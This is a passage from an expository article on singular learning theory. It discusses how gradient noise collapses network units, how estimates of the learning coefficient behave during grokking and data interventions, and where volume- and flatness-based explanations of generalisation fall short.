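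### How noise can remove units

Gradient noise can also favour degenerate solutions for reasons largely unrelated to volume. In a simple example, one unit has incoming weight w and outgoing weight q, and every input is 1, so the output is qw when w is positive. Half the labels are 0.6 and half are −0.5. The loss is half the squared error, and training uses one example at a time.

Both weights start at a small positive number u. The output u² is close to zero, so a step with learning rate η on an example with label y multiplies both weights by about 1 + ηy. With η = 1, the factor is 1.6 for one label and 0.5 for the other. The average factor is 1.05, so the weights grow on average. But one step of each kind multiplies them by 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8, and after 50 steps of each kind they are about 70,000 times smaller than at the start. The weights shrink towards zero in almost every run, and the average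 grows only because of a few runs that happen to get unusually many steps with the 1.6 factor.

The average label is 0.05, so the expected loss is lowest at qw = 0.05 and the origin is a saddle. Gradient descent on the full data set would move away from it. With single examples and η = 0.1, the two factors are 1.06 and 0.95. Their product is 1.007, so the unit slowly grows. Just above η = 1/3, the product falls below 1 and the unit shrinks. A larger learning rate therefore leads to a simpler network, even though the loss function, and so the volume of every low-loss region, is unchanged.

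Duplicate units can attract each other in the same way. When two units differ slightly, each training step changes the difference roughly in proportion to its current size. Noise can then shrink the difference towards zero even when the average gradient pushes the units apart.

Feng Chen, Daniel Kunin and colleagues named this effect "stochastic collapse" in 2023. They derived a condition for it based on the curvature of the loss relative to the strength of the noise, and they found vanishing and redundant units in trained deep networks. They also showed in a linear model that collapse could improve generalisation, which may partly explain why it often helps to start training with a long phase at a high learning rate.

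Parameter settings with exactly vanishing or duplicate units have zero volume, so stochastic collapse can favour degeneracy more strongly than sampling by volume would. The collapse also depends on the learning rate and batch size, which do not appear in the definition of the learning coefficient.

### The learning coefficient during training

If training moves towards more degenerate solutions, estimates of the learning coefficient λ should fall. The clearest case so far is grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but does badly on new data for a long time before suddenly improving.

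In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained a network to add numbers modulo a prime p, where the sum starts again from zero when it reaches p. For p = 53 there are 2,809 pairs of numbers, and they used 40% of them for training. The network had about 163,000 weights and one hidden layer of 1,024 units that square their inputs. They trained it from 100 random starts and estimated λ from the training data alone.

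Training accuracy rose almost at once, while accuracy on the other pairs stayed low. The estimate of λ peaked, then fell as accuracy on the other pairs climbed. Cullen and colleagues interpret this as a move from a memorising solution to a more degenerate one that generalises. The same pattern appeared for other primes, widths, learning rates and amounts of weight decay.

Cullen and colleagues also tracked the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the loss function's curvatures. It rose and fell with λ during the transition, so the transition alone doesn't show that λ captures anything beyond ordinary curvature. The two diverged only after the network had generalised, when λ kept falling but the trace began to rise. They suggest that weight decay was still simplifying the network while making the loss steeper in the directions that mattered.

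Their formulas for λ are harder to reconcile with this interpretation. For a memorising solution in which only the output weights have been fitted, they derive a λ between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2, where K is the number of hidden units. For p = 53 and K = 1,024, this is between about 2,800 and 27,100. For a typical generalising solution, their formula is K(3p − 1)/2, or about 80,900, so the generalising solution would be less degenerate.

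Cullen and colleagues allow for generalising solutions that use fewer distinct units, each of which contributes 79 to λ. By this formula, λ would fall below the top of the memorising range with 343 or fewer distinct units, and below the whole range with 35 or fewer. But they found that the final estimate of λ grows in proportion to the network's width, even though networks of every width they tried generalise. This suggests that wider networks use more distinct units instead of leaving them spare. The two formulas don't explain the measured fall in λ, but they don't show that it is wrong either, because they are not strictly comparable: the one for memorising keeps the first layer fixed.

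λ can also rise as a network learns, so a fall in λ is not a general sign of learning. A network that always gives the same answer has very few constraints on its weights, and it has to satisfy more of them as it learns to respond to its inputs. Cullen and colleagues cite Jesse Hoogland and colleagues (2025), who linked changes in estimated λ during the training of small transformer language models to the appearance of new linguistic abilities. Such changes can mark the stages of training without showing that degeneracy caused the improvement.

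The correlation between λ and compressibility described earlier has a similar limit, because a network that has collapsed to a constant output is easier to compress than any useful one.

### From correlation to intervention

Several studies have found that low λ correlates with good generalisation. According to Muta and Imaizumi, Lau and colleagues observed that trained solutions with smaller local coefficients tended to generalise better. A third factor could explain correlations like this, including the one in grokking. Weight decay, for example, might lower λ and improve generalisation through separate routes.

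In the grokking experiments, the estimate of λ peaked before accuracy on unseen pairs jumped, so it might help predict that jump. A harder test would be to fix a prediction rule in advance, apply it to new runs that include some that never generalise, and check whether it does better than training loss, weight size or the Hessian trace. Cullen and colleagues compare the curves but do not run a test of this kind.

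Wang and Murfet came closest to intervening on λ when they changed the training data to influence which algorithm a transformer learned for classifying sequences of brackets. One algorithm checks whether the brackets nest properly, and the other checks only whether there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. They classify a sequence such as ")(" differently, because it has equal numbers of each but does not nest properly. Both algorithms classified the original training data perfectly, so the loss did not favour either one.

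If two solutions have the same loss, a Bayesian posterior for a large data set puts more probability on the one with the lower λ. Wang and Murfet therefore estimated how strongly each training example affected the λ of each algorithm. The effects differed most for sequences that almost nest or almost have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. When they changed the share of these examples and retrained, the proportion of networks that learned each algorithm shifted. In a language model with three million parameters, a related method sped up or delayed the formation of a circuit that continues repeated patterns.

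This is better evidence than a correlation, because Wang and Murfet used the theory to choose the change in advance. But it doesn't isolate the effect of λ, because changing the mix of examples also changes the gradients throughout training, so one algorithm might become easier to learn for reasons unrelated to its volume. A useful control would be a change in the data that speeds up the learning of one algorithm without affecting the difference between the two coefficients.

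### Why should the favoured functions be the right ones?

Joar Skalse, one of Mingard's co-authors, argued in 2023 that singular learning theory does not explain why networks generalise. The theory describes which functions a Bayesian learner favours, but not why those functions should be the right ones for real data. In the bracket task, for example, a preference for the more degenerate algorithm leads to the intended rule only if that rule is the more degenerate one.

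An artificial network shows how strong the objection is. Assign a fixed random sign s(x), either +1 or −1, to every possible image x, and replace a network's output f(x) with s(x)·f(x). The change leaves every fibre and every parameter symmetry as it was. The Fisher matrix is the same too, because s(x)² = 1. But if this network has to learn labels y of +1 or −1, its squared error is

(s(x)·f(x) − y)² = (f(x) − s(x)·y)²,

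so it faces the same problem as the original network trained on random labels. It may fit the training images, but it will do no better than chance on new ones. The two networks have exactly the same degeneracy, and only the original generalises on natural images.

Defenders of the theory can reply that λ depends on the target as well as the network. Natural labels are effectively random for the altered network, so fitting them would take nearly all its units. λ would then be high, and the formula λ/n would correctly predict a high error. The theory therefore distinguishes the two cases once λ is known, but it doesn't explain why λ should be low for ordinary networks on natural images. That depends on the images as much as on the geometry of the parameters.

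The third premise, that simple functions generalise on natural data, has mostly indirect support. Peleg and Hein cite a 2017 experiment by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues, in which a convolutional network fitted CIFAR-10 perfectly with either its true labels or random ones. No function can generalise from random labels, so the network's success on the true ones must depend partly on the structure of the data. The experiment does not identify that structure or show that small λ is the right measure of simplicity for it.

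### Flatness and rescaling

Many researchers have tried to explain generalisation by the flatness, or low curvature, of minima. Laurent Dinh and colleagues objected in 2017 that one can change the curvature at a solution without changing the function the network computes. In the earlier one-unit example, rescaling raises the curvature about fiftyfold. Rescaling can therefore make a minimum very sharp without changing the test error, so curvature alone cannot determine generalisation.

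The learning coefficient avoids this objection because it is invariant under rescaling and other smooth changes of coordinates. But it achieves this by ignoring how large a nonzero curvature is, which may matter in practice. Directions with curvature 1 and 0.000001 both add ½ to λ, although the second is a thousand times as wide at the same loss. With a finite data set, this difference can affect which solution has the higher posterior probability. SGD also depends on the coordinates, since the curvature limits its step size.

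The volume argument depends on the choice of coordinates, because weights drawn evenly from parameter space in one set of coordinates are generally not drawn evenly in another. The random-sampling theorems and experiments therefore depend on how the weights are written. Only the exponent that describes how volume shrinks in the limit of very small losses stays the same.

Even when parameter settings are compared in the same coordinates, the flattest do not always generalise. One example is a two-layer ReLU network that has to learn whether two of its input bits are equal. All the flattest solutions provably generalise if the first layer has no biases, but if it has biases, at least one of the flattest solutions fails on every unseen input.

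### How much data does the argument need?

The λ/n formula explains little about networks with more parameters than examples, where an explanation seems most necessary. The calculation with p holds for any n, but p has to be large enough for the data set, and nobody can compute p for a network trained on photographs or text.

Large language models are closer to the large-data limit, but no setting of their weights reproduces the true distribution of text. A difference in loss can then outweigh any difference in λ, because the free energy multiplies the loss by n and λ only by log n.

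### When the more degenerate solution is worse

The balance between n and log n can also make a posterior favour a solution that is too simple. Suppose a complicated solution is exactly right, and a simple one has an expected loss 0.001 higher but a λ 100 lower. Compared with the simple solution, the complicated one's higher λ adds 100·log n to its free energy, and its lower loss subtracts 0.001·n. Ignoring constants, the simple solution has the lower free energy until n reaches about 1.4 million.

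The complicated solution predicts better once n exceeds 100,000, because by the λ/n formula it adds 100/n to the error and removes 0.001. Between 100,000 and 1.4 million examples, most of the posterior is therefore on the solution that predicts less well. This happens because the free energy adds up the errors at all earlier sample sizes, including the small ones at which the complicated solution did badly, and its smaller errors later on take many more examples to offset them.

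Collapse caused by gradient noise has no such turning point. In the example with labels 0.6 and −0.5, a vanished unit predicts 0 instead of the average label, 0.05, which adds 0.00125 to the expected loss. Estimating the average from n examples would add about 0.151/n. Losing the unit therefore helps when there are fewer than 121 examples, because the alternative is to fit noise, and hurts when there are more. But whether the unit vanishes depends on the learning rate, not on n. At a learning rate of 1, the network would lose the unit even with a million fresh examples.
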